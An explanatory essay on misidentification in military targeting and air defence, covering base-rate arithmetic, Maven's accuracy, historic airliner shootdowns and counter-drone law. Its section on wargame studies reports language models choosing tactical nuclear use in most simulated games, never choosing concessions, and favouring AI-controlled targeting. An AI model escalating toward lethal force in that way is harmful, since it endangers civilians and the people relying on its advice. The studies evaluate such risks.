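"Independent" here means that when one source is wrong about an object, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. A radar classifier and a call to the control tower are close to independent, but two programs that analyse the same radar track are not. If the second program confirms every real alert but also repeats four-fifths of the first program's false alarms, the share of real alerts rises only from 16 to 19 per cent. A crew that sees two matching labels, and does not know that both came from one radar, could easily believe the share is 78 per cent, as it would be if the sources were independent.

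The same problem arises when software searches for faces. Clearview AI, an American company, has offered Ukraine its facial-recognition system. Wood and colleagues report that the company claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media, and they describe the system's reliability as unclear. Even if it wrongly matched only one image in a million, a single search of those images would produce about 2,000 wrong matches.

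### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the alert threshold catches more threats and raises more false alarms. Only a better classifier or better sensors can reduce both missed threats and false alarms. The table shows the results of three threshold settings on the same 1,000 tracks. The middle row shows the system described above, and the figures for the other two rows are invented.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged, of 10 | Harmless tracks flagged, of 990 | Share of alerts that are real |
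|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 198 | 5% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| High | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |

The best setting depends on what happens after an alert. A low setting that produces about 200 false alarms but misses almost nothing may be acceptable if an analyst responds by pointing a camera at the object, but it would be disastrous if a gun crew responds by firing.

Maven brings these two uses close together. CSIS says an operator can select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or weapons and order the strike in one interface. A Pentagon official said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems. The time saved is valuable, but moving a detection by hand between systems also gave people chances to question it. A threshold that someone chose for deciding where to look can end up determining which targets are struck.

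Decision theory offers a rule for the choice. Call the probability that the object is a threat *p*, the cost of a wrongful attack *W* and the cost of a missed threat *M*. If the crew attacks, it does wrong only when the object is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Attacking has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

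*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful attack and a missed threat are equally bad, the crew should attack when the probability of a threat is above 50 per cent. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if a wrongful attack is four times as bad as a missed threat, and falls to 10 per cent if a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongful attack. A single alert that puts the probability at 16 per cent justifies firing only if a missed threat is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful attack.

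The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a firing threshold how its designer weighed the two kinds of error, and this may be its best use. An engineer who lets a weapon fire when the probability of a threat is 20 per cent has treated a missed threat as at least four times as bad as an attack on something harmless. The engineer may never have thought of it that way, and the commander may never have agreed to it.

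The simple version leaves out two things that matter beside a runway. First, shooting down a real drone also does harm, because the wreckage lands somewhere. If that harm is *D*, the threshold rises to *W* / (*W* + *M* − *D*). Second, the crew can find out more before it chooses. If each mistake does 100 units of harm, the probability of a threat is 16 per cent, and the wreckage is ignored, the expected harm is 84 units from attacking and 16 from holding fire. A telephone call that settles the matter half the time, and leaves enough time to fire, reduces the expected harm to 8.

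### Why the law does not reduce to the formula

The formula will recommend an attack on almost any evidence if the threat is serious enough. If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a wrongful attack, it recommends attacking whenever the probability of a threat is above 1 per cent. The law of armed conflict still requires a reasonable belief that the target is a military objective. A 1 per cent chance does not meet that standard however great the possible disaster, though the scale of the disaster may justify acting on less complete information.

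The formula also places no limit on how the commander weighs the two mistakes. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A commander who privately counts the lives of foreign civilians at a tenth of their value would get a threshold of 9 per cent with no error in the arithmetic, even though the law protects civilians whatever their nationality.

Nor does the formula reflect the duty to look for less harmful options, since it compares only the ones somebody has listed.

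The law sometimes permits attacks that the formula would rule out. Where soldiers may attack enemy fighters on status alone, missing a fighter who threatens nobody at that moment does almost no harm, so an attack on that fighter would hardly ever meet the formula's threshold. The formula is therefore useful for examining a threshold that someone proposes to build into a machine, but it is a poor test of whether an attack is lawful.

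### How well Maven recognises objects

The 95 per cent in these calculations is generous. According to press reports in 2024, Maven's identifications were correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Its training images came disproportionately from deserts, and it did worse in other landscapes.

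Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, gives an older, higher figure of about 80 per cent for an early Maven algorithm a week into its first combat trials. That algorithm picked out people, vehicles and types of building in video from one model of drone. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that Maven got worse.

Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. Software that recognises 60 per cent of tanks might flag almost nothing else, or it might also flag every large lorry. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody outside the programme can work out what share of Maven's yellow boxes contain a real target.

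Newer public figures mostly measure speed. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 about 20 people using Maven matched a celebrated American targeting cell from the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff, and that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS says that performance has improved dramatically since those exercises and that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error rate to support either claim. In an undated trade report, Potomac Officers Club's *Digital Modernization*, Mark Munsell of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven's image analysis, calls current object identification insufficient and says analysts and commanders expect it to be "100 percent accurate."

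### Unfamiliar conditions, camouflage and decoys

A classifier learns from examples, so its tested accuracy holds only for conditions like those in the examples. Snow covers a vehicle's edges and changes its contrast with the ground, so a network trained on images of tanks against sand may lose many of the features it uses to recognize them.

A classifier's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. Many classifiers have a fixed list of categories and divide a total score of 1 among them. If the developers left microlights off the list, the classifier must still assign a microlight to one of the listed categories, and "attack drone" may be the nearest fit. The score then shows only that the object resembles a drone more than it resembles a bird or an airliner, not that it belongs to any of these categories. Engineers can add an "unknown" category, or a check that compares new data with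 the training data, but these measures also miss cases.

Unlike bad weather, an enemy adapts to the software. Camouflage makes the software miss real targets, and decoys make it flag false ones. Armies were already using inflatable tanks as decoys in the Second World War. If a force hides 10 missile launchers among 40 good copies, only 20 per cent of the objects that look like launchers are real, however well the software recognises the shape.

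A second sensor helps only if the decoy was not built to fool it. A plywood launcher with a heater inside can fool both an ordinary camera and a thermal one. A decoy can therefore make two cues wrong together even if they are independent for a farmer's lorry, and the jump from 16 to 78 per cent disappears for the most carefully made decoys.

This contest can harm civilians. If fighters start to move rockets in ordinary delivery vans, analysts will label some vans as targets, and a system retrained on those labels will flag more vans that are only delivering bread.

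### Intent

Sensors cannot observe intent, so software has to infer it from behaviour and communications. The odds calculation shows that some behaviour is weak evidence. Nearly every drone attacking the fuel depot flies towards it, but if the depot lies under the approach to the runway, perhaps half of all harmless traffic does too. A track pointing at the depot is then only about twice as common among attackers as among harmless traffic, and it raises a 1 per cent chance of a threat to about 2 per cent.

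Intent is also harder to learn from examples than aircraft type. Investigators can tell from a wreck whether it was a drone or a microlight, but not what the pilot would have done in the next minute. Even a pilot who turned away may have lost his nerve or may never have meant any harm. The labelled examples of "hostile intent" would therefore consist largely of analysts' earlier opinions, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce those opinions, including the wrong ones.

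Armed forces have nonetheless started to use language models, the type of program behind chatbots, for this work. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. CSIS, which relays his account, does not say how often such readings are correct. Most of the public evidence on how these models judge an adversary comes from wargames.

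### Language models in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, all now old, in a simulation where eight imaginary countries dealt with one another for 14 turns. In each game, the same model made every country's decisions. Each model played three scenarios ten times each. No model significantly reduced tension over a game in any scenario, and sudden jumps in escalation were hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 per cent.

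*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people, which most of this research does not do. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose an action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The differences were not all towards aggression, since all three models favoured "Hold fire unless fired upon" more than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, however, were more likely than the experts to let an AI-enabled weapon do the targeting.

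When Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. A tool that simulates pacifists and sociopaths in much the same way is poorly suited to predicting what a particular enemy commander intends to do, though newer models may do better.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of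 its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

The rules of the game make these numbers less alarming. Each turn, territory moves towards the side that has escalated more, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins, so a player who concedes loses territory. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that they responded to the game's incentives. But the rules cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.2 played under the same rules and lost every open-ended game against the other models through restraint.

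Later work makes it even harder to give a single rate of nuclear use. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and the language of the prompt. Three Claude models launched 52 times in two of the English scenarios, but only 5 times in 180 runs when the prompts were in Japanese. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

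The same model used nuclear weapons almost always, sometimes or almost never, depending on who designed the exercise. That is a strong reason not to treat any of these rates as a forecast of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

An adviser whose answer depends on the wording or language of the question is a problem, so this sensitivity is not a reason to ignore the experiments. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness, and a military tool might use one that allows less. Consistent answers would not prove good judgement, because the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

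Simulated play may not predict real advice, and the artificial rules are only one reason. An officer who uses Maven is more likely to ask for a summary of last night's vehicle movements than for a decision on nuclear war, and can ask follow-up questions or ignore the answer. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a system configured for real use may behave differently and needs its own tests. The main list of answers in their study also had no option to request more information, which is what the crew beside the runway most needs to do. No human took part in the games that Rivera and Payne ran, so those games cannot show what happens when a person receives a model's reading and then has to decide.

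Payne's games come close to testing how well a model reads intent, because each model had to forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation ladder that runs up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some of the worst misses came at the end of games with deadlines. In one, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns and Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

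In another of those games, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose only a final nuclear warning, but a rule that simulates accidents turned the warning into an attack, and the result was full nuclear war. Payne counts this as a failure of prediction too, although Gemini was roughly right about what its opponent intended. Under the rules, a player sees only what the other side did, not whether it was intentional.

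## Air defence beside civilian air traffic

An air-defence crew has to judge an aircraft's intent from its movement on a radar screen, usually within minutes. Official inquiries into some of the worst mistakes describe in detail how crews and automatic systems together responded to an unknown aircraft. The weapons in these cases used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, so only some of the lessons apply to newer software.

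### How a crew identifies an aircraft

The quickest way for a ship or ground station to identify an aircraft is to send a signal that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Armed forces call this identification friend or foe (IFF). Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, with a four-digit code from air-traffic control. Mode II is for military aircraft, and Mode IV is an encrypted exchange that only friendly forces can complete. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may be broken or switched off by accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

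A civil transponder code does not prove that an aircraft is an airliner either. Iranian military aircraft had answered in every transponder mode and had sometimes flown along airline routes, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The same inquiry shows that each of the other clues also proved little over the Persian Gulf that summer.

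Airliners follow set corridors called airways, but the Gulf had 18 airways, which covered at least half of its navigable water. Timetables help ships identify airliners only if flights leave on time and the ships receive the timetables. The American command first sent one to its ships on 28 June 1988, five days before the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. Speed was a poor way to tell airliners from fighters, since an Airbus climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

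American ships broadcast warnings on distress frequencies, often without making clear which aircraft they meant. Each ship had only one radio for the civil band, and changing its preset frequency could take an hour, so crews could not readily listen to pilots talking to controllers. If a pilot ignored the warnings, the ship's next step was to lock on with fire-control radar, which airliners have no equipment to detect. In June 1988 a British Airways pilot who obeyed an American frigate's instruction to turn nearly hit another airliner.

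### What the automatic modes do

Automatic modes take over some of this work when people would be too slow. The American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner, had several switched on. One rule relabelled an unidentified track as "assumed enemy" if it was flying very high at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, more than twice the cruising speed of an Airbus. Others raised an alert when a track came inside a set range. A close-in gun was in automatic mode but under a "hold fire" order.

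In auto-fire mode, the Patriot missile system fires unless its operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in 2017 for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the system was among the first American weapons with what people now call lethal autonomy.

Such a mode exists mostly because a crew may not have time to decide on each missile separately. If eight missiles arrive together and the crew has 40 seconds between a reliable track and the last useful launch, it can deal with only four of them at ten seconds per decision.

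### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz fired on a helicopter from Vincennes. The cruiser opened fire on the boats at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, and 27 minutes late, flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force.

Investigators recovered the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, and compared them with what the crew said and did.

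| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Fighting the gunboats |
| 10:19–10:20 | Civil code, Mode III 6760 | Begins radio warnings; an operator reads a brief Mode II reply and announces an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 28 miles away and closing | Tells headquarters it will engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away |
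| 10:22 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire at 20 miles; crew locks on with fire-control radar |
| 10:23 | Still climbing, about 15 miles away | An operator begins to report falling altitude |
| 10:24:05 | About 13,000 feet, 9 miles away | Captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit |

All 290 people on board died. The aircraft had stayed in its airway, climbed steadily and sent its civil code from take-off to impact.

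The F-14 label probably began with a console setting. An operator had set the IFF console to accept replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas, and that window did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, and investigators thought it plausible that he had picked up a Mode II reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply appeared only once, but the crew kept the F-14 label. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

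The altitude error is stranger, because the operator who called out a descent, shouting by the end, had a read-out that would have shown the aircraft climbing. Medical experts put this down to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people reject data that do not fit what they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack, since intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The captain's air-defence adviser had the same read-out and did not check it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he trusted. The captain was watching the gunboats, and the large screens he relied on could not show altitude in real time.

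Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. He added that without the F-14 report the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

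Standing guidance required ships to identify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", although airlines flew from Bandar Abbas every day. Crist ordered a correction. Crowe defended the captain's suspicion of the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and wrote that the proof never came. If he was right, the most damaging label was on the track before anyone misread anything. But the altitude, one of the best clues available, was on the console beside the captain.

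The Pentagon was judging its own crew, so its finding that nobody was culpable deserves some scepticism. The data are more credible because they contradict both the crew and Crowe's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had described an aircraft diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles an hour.

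### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its inquiry, without a timeline. It found that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

The system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot's tasks in that war were to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. A wrong label therefore made an aircraft that the battery had no reason to engage appear to be a missile seconds from impact.

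Mode IV should have caught the mistake, but it "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that blamed "too many points of failure" in identification. Crews also couldn't easily consult anyone else, because links between Patriot and other radar systems were largely missing and some batteries had only a weak connection to their own battalion headquarters.

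The Defense Science Board also criticised how crews used the system. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because of the base-rate problem, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. The US Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches two of eleven engagements.

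### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, five days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran raised its air-defence alert at about 4:00 a.m. World of Aviation reported that the military took over authorising departures and at 6:10 cleared flight 752 to leave Tehran. A missile unit shot the airliner down about five minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

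Iranian investigators traced the error to the unit's radar, which was 107 degrees out because nobody had allowed for the unit's new position after a recent move, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). A radar measures direction relative to its vehicle, so someone has to enter which way the vehicle points. If the entry is wrong, every track is rotated around the battery by the same angle, while distance, speed and height stay correct. An airliner climbing away from the airport could then look like an aircraft or missile heading for Tehran.

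The operator asked the coordination centre for confirmation, did not get it, and fired anyway, against procedure. The centre had cleared the flight, so civil controllers and the military were in contact that morning, but the information never reached the operator.

Almost all of this comes from Iran's account of its own forces. Iran's final report changed the figure for this error to 105 degrees. PS752 Justice's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* reports that missile experts found it conceivable that an operator had introduced such an error, but holds that Iran still had to explain how. It also notes that a unit in regular contact with its command would have had the whole network's picture of the sky, which could have exposed a badly misplaced track.

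### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku lost its GPS signal in Russian airspace and could not land at Grozny in bad weather. The captain had decided to turn back when the cockpit recorder picked up two bangs outside the aircraft, 24 seconds apart. All three hydraulic systems failed within about half a minute of the first bang, and the main controls had failed by 05:13:32 GMT. Eight minutes later, at 05:21:42, a liaison officer told Grozny that "Operation Carpet", the Russian procedure for clearing civil aircraft from the airspace, was under way. Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* gives these times from Kazakhstan's preliminary report.

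The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakh investigators concluded that warhead fragments had presumably caused the damage but could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Azerbaijani officials blamed a Russian Pantsir-S air-defence system, and Türkiye Gazetesi's *İki yıl önce düşen Azerbaycan uçağına ilişkin yeni görüntüler ortaya çıktı* reports that Russian defences were firing at Ukrainian drones at the time.

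Moscow and Baku settled the AZAL crash case in April 2026. Daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released* refers to a 2026 statement that attributes the crash to an unintentional action by Russian air defence. Kazakhstan's investigation was still open on 1 May, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). A political settlement can establish who pays without explaining what the air defence crew saw on its screen.

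### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, according to the US Central Command statement in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). All six crew members survived. Anonymous sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles, and that Kuwaiti forces had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If so, a pilot in another aircraft made the mistake, rather than an automatic battery. A former American pilot quoted in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* called the incident "perplexing", because flying without a working transponder does not in itself show hostile intent.

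One day earlier, an Iranian drone had evaded the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to a US Army investigation reported in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Nobody has shown that this attack caused the next day's event, but any crew in Kuwait that morning knew that missing a threat could get people killed.

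### Where the errors arose

| Case | Machine error | Human error | Bad configuration | Missing contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | None found in the radar data | False altitude reports that nobody checked | IFF window left on the airport; "assumed enemy" as the default | Tower did not warn the flight of the battle; ship could not readily use control frequencies |
| Patriot, 2003 | Wrong classification; poor Mode IV performance | Probably too much trust in the label, which training encouraged | Automatic protocol designed for heavy missile attack | Weak links between military units; civil contact was not at issue |
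| Ukraine International 752 | None reported | Radar left unaligned; operator fired without confirmation | Direction wrong by 105 to 107 degrees | Clearance did not reach the battery |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Grozny learned of the closure eight minutes after the controls failed |

Sorting the errors is partly a matter of judgement, because a person also caused each bad configuration. Still, only the Patriot case includes a clear machine error. A better classifier could not have corrected the radar error near Tehran, because it would have received the same rotated track. A model trained on tracks labelled "assumed enemy" by default would reproduce that assumption.

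The next accident may be harder to investigate if it involves a learned classifier, because investigators would have no rules to read line by line. The Aegis investigators could read the ship's rules that way, and they could recover each track and many of the operators' button presses from the tapes.

Some of the evidence favours more software. A simple program could have compared the spoken word "descending" with the recorded altitude and flagged the conflict. Crowe recommended a similar aid, an indicator on the large display showing whether a track was climbing or descending.

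### When automatic fire makes sense

The best argument for automatic fire is Patriot's record against ballistic missiles, its main task in 2003. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Slower crews might have let some through, and almost certainly would against a large salvo.

That argument depends on what else is in the sky. When dozens of missiles are coming and no civil aircraft are near, waiting for a person to decide loses more lives than it saves. The reverse is true when there is one possible missile among hundreds of airliners. Commanders can change modes as conditions change, but the Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, so there may be no safe moment to switch. It recommended more operator control over major actions. The army briefing went further and urged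 units to run Patriot manually.

Manual control does not prevent mistakes by itself. People made the decisions to fire aboard Vincennes and near Tehran, and they were wrong both times. A more promising arrangement limits automatic fire to tracks that no airliner could produce, such as a steep descent at several times the speed of sound, and leaves all other decisions to a crew that can reach civilian air traffic controllers. Even this limit can fail, since Patriot has classified an ordinary aircraft as a ballistic missile.

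### Closing the airspace early

The surest way to protect airliners is to keep them out of the area. Iran had more than two hours to close its airspace between raising its alert and clearing flight 752 for takeoff. At Bandar Abbas in 1988, the next scheduled civil departure after flight 655 was at 12:40, so closing the airport for two hours would have delayed only one airliner. The Iranian military had warned the tower about fighting before but did not that morning.

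Closing a whole region's airspace for months would disrupt a great deal of civilian traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week of July 1988, when the war between Iran and Iraq had already lasted for years. Closures strand passengers, delay medical flights and push traffic into other crowded corridors. An enemy may also infer from a sudden closure that an attack is coming, so a government planning an attack has a reason to keep its airports open.

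Leaving the choice to airlines did not work well in the Gulf. In September 1987 the United States warned them that its ships might fire on aircraft that did not identify themselves, but few airlines changed their routes. An airline that diverts a flight pays for the extra fuel at once, even though the flight would probably have arrived safely on its usual route.

Short closures on the worst nights look much easier to justify. Suppose that on one such night in a thousand, a crew would shoot down an airliner carrying 176 people. Closing the airspace on every such night would then save about one life every six nights on average, while delaying flights by some hours. The true rate is unknown, and a government that closes its airspace early will usually find afterwards that nothing happened.

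Even when airspace is closed early, some civilian aircraft are still flying. The closure puts them in a new danger, because a missile crew that believes all civilian flights have landed has more reason to treat any remaining track as an enemy. Missile batteries therefore have to receive the closure order together with a list of the flights that have not yet landed.

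## Counter-drone weapons and troops among civil authorities at home

A government can close its airspace in wartime to protect airliners from its own missile crews, but in peacetime soldiers who want to stop a drone have to do it while airliners keep flying. They also have to work under civil law, often beside police forces that fly their own drones. The United States and Germany have both changed their rules on this since December 2025. In Texas, a dispute over one laser closed a city's airport for a night.

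### Who may stop a drone over the United States

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is normally a federal crime, so anyone who shoots at one needs an exemption. The military's exemption is 10 U.S.C. 130i, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets the defence secretary authorise troops, civilian staff and contractors with protective duties to act against a drone that threatens a covered site. They may track the drone, intercept its control signals, jam it, take it over, or destroy it with "reasonable force". Covered sites include nuclear bases, missile-defence sites, test ranges and other closed installations that the secretary certifies as critical. A passenger airport does not qualify in its own right, even if it adjoins a base that does.

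The Pentagon must coordinate with the transportation secretary and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civil air traffic, before implementing the section in any way that might affect aviation safety. If the transportation secretary warns that the Pentagon's methods would harm civil aviation, the defence secretary must consult him about reducing the harm. The FAA cannot veto a shot, but it keeps its powers over airspace, so an administrator who thinks a weapon is unsafe can still ground every aircraft near it.

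Border agents and federal police rely on a different statute with the same name, section 124n of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. It lets the departments of Homeland Security and Justice act against a "credible threat", which each department defines in consultation with the transportation secretary. In December 2025 Congress extended the power to more police forces, including some state and local ones, if they train for it, according to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Several bodies may now lawfully fire at the same object, and each knows where its own drones are better than the others do.

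The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. Soldiers who defend their own base against a drone under 130i have that authorisation, but they would generally need some other authority to search the drone operator's van and arrest him for smuggling. The Act does not bind National Guard troops under a state governor's command. It also does not stop the military from helping police indirectly, and other statutes let the military lend equipment, train officers and pass on information. Police can therefore obtain military weapons or radar data without soldiers making any arrests.

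### The German change

Germany is stricter, because its constitution narrowly limits the use of the armed forces at home in peacetime. A state government can ask for their help to prevent a disaster or an especially serious accident. Until this year, soldiers helping a state against drones could not use weapons or any other means of stopping one, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the government bill that changed the rule. The bill lets them use both against unmanned aircraft to prevent such an accident. Volksstimme's *Amtshilfe der Bundeswehr bei Drohnen-Abwehr* describes weapons as a last resort, for a drone presumably intended for use against human life or a critical installation.

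The bill also shortens the chain of approval. Previously the defence minister had to decide in consultation with the interior minister. Now the Defence Ministry decides at the state's request and only has to inform the Interior Ministry. Because the minister no longer has to make the decision personally, lower-ranking officials can make it. But a drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses a three-kilometre airport in two and a half minutes, and no state government could send a request to Berlin and get an answer in that time. The procedure suits deployments agreed in advance, for example after repeated sightings.

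The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The upper house let it through on 6 March, and the law was to take effect the day after promulgation. In June the Bundeswehr's legal guide, *Rechtslage Inland* (2026), described the gaps in the law as closed. In September, however, the federal government and the states were discussing further counter-drone powers after a series of sabotage attacks, according to *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026).

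Under German law, who may act against a drone still depends partly on who sent it, which people on the ground may not know. The Bundeswehr could already use force against drones of any origin over its own bases, according to the Bundestag's research service. It is also responsible for national defence against a military attack from abroad. An unexplained drone over a civilian power station is a police matter until a German state asks for help. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) defends roughly this division for reconnaissance drones, with soldiers guarding military sites and state police guarding civilian ones. But the pilots are often untraceable, as Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) notes, so the police may be unable to tell whether a drone was sent by a hobbyist or a foreign state.

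### El Paso, February 2026

Fort Bliss, a large army base, lies beside El Paso International Airport, which handles about 100 flights a day for a city of nearly 700,000. The Pentagon wanted to use a counter-drone laser there. Its officials were due to discuss the risks with the FAA on 20 February, but the Pentagon did not want to wait, according to Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*.

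The Pentagon lent the laser, a 20-kilowatt weapon mounted on a vehicle, to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within Homeland Security. Earlier in the week of the closure, CBP agents fired it near Fort Bliss at what they took to be a Mexican cartel's drone. An American official told NPR that the object appeared to have been a mylar party balloon (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). Several sources gave CBS News the same account.

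At 11:30 p.m. on 10 February the FAA closed the airspace within ten nautical miles of El Paso, from the ground to 18,000 feet, for ten days, according to the notice to pilots reported by DroneXL (2026). The notice warned that violators risked being shot down. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, had not told the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security about the closure, according to CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down*.

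Air ambulances had to divert to Las Cruces in New Mexico, about 45 miles away. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures (Military Times, *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*, 2026). The mayor complained that nobody had consulted the city, the airport or the hospitals. The FAA lifted the closure about eight hours after it began, within minutes of White House staff discussing it at a morning meeting.

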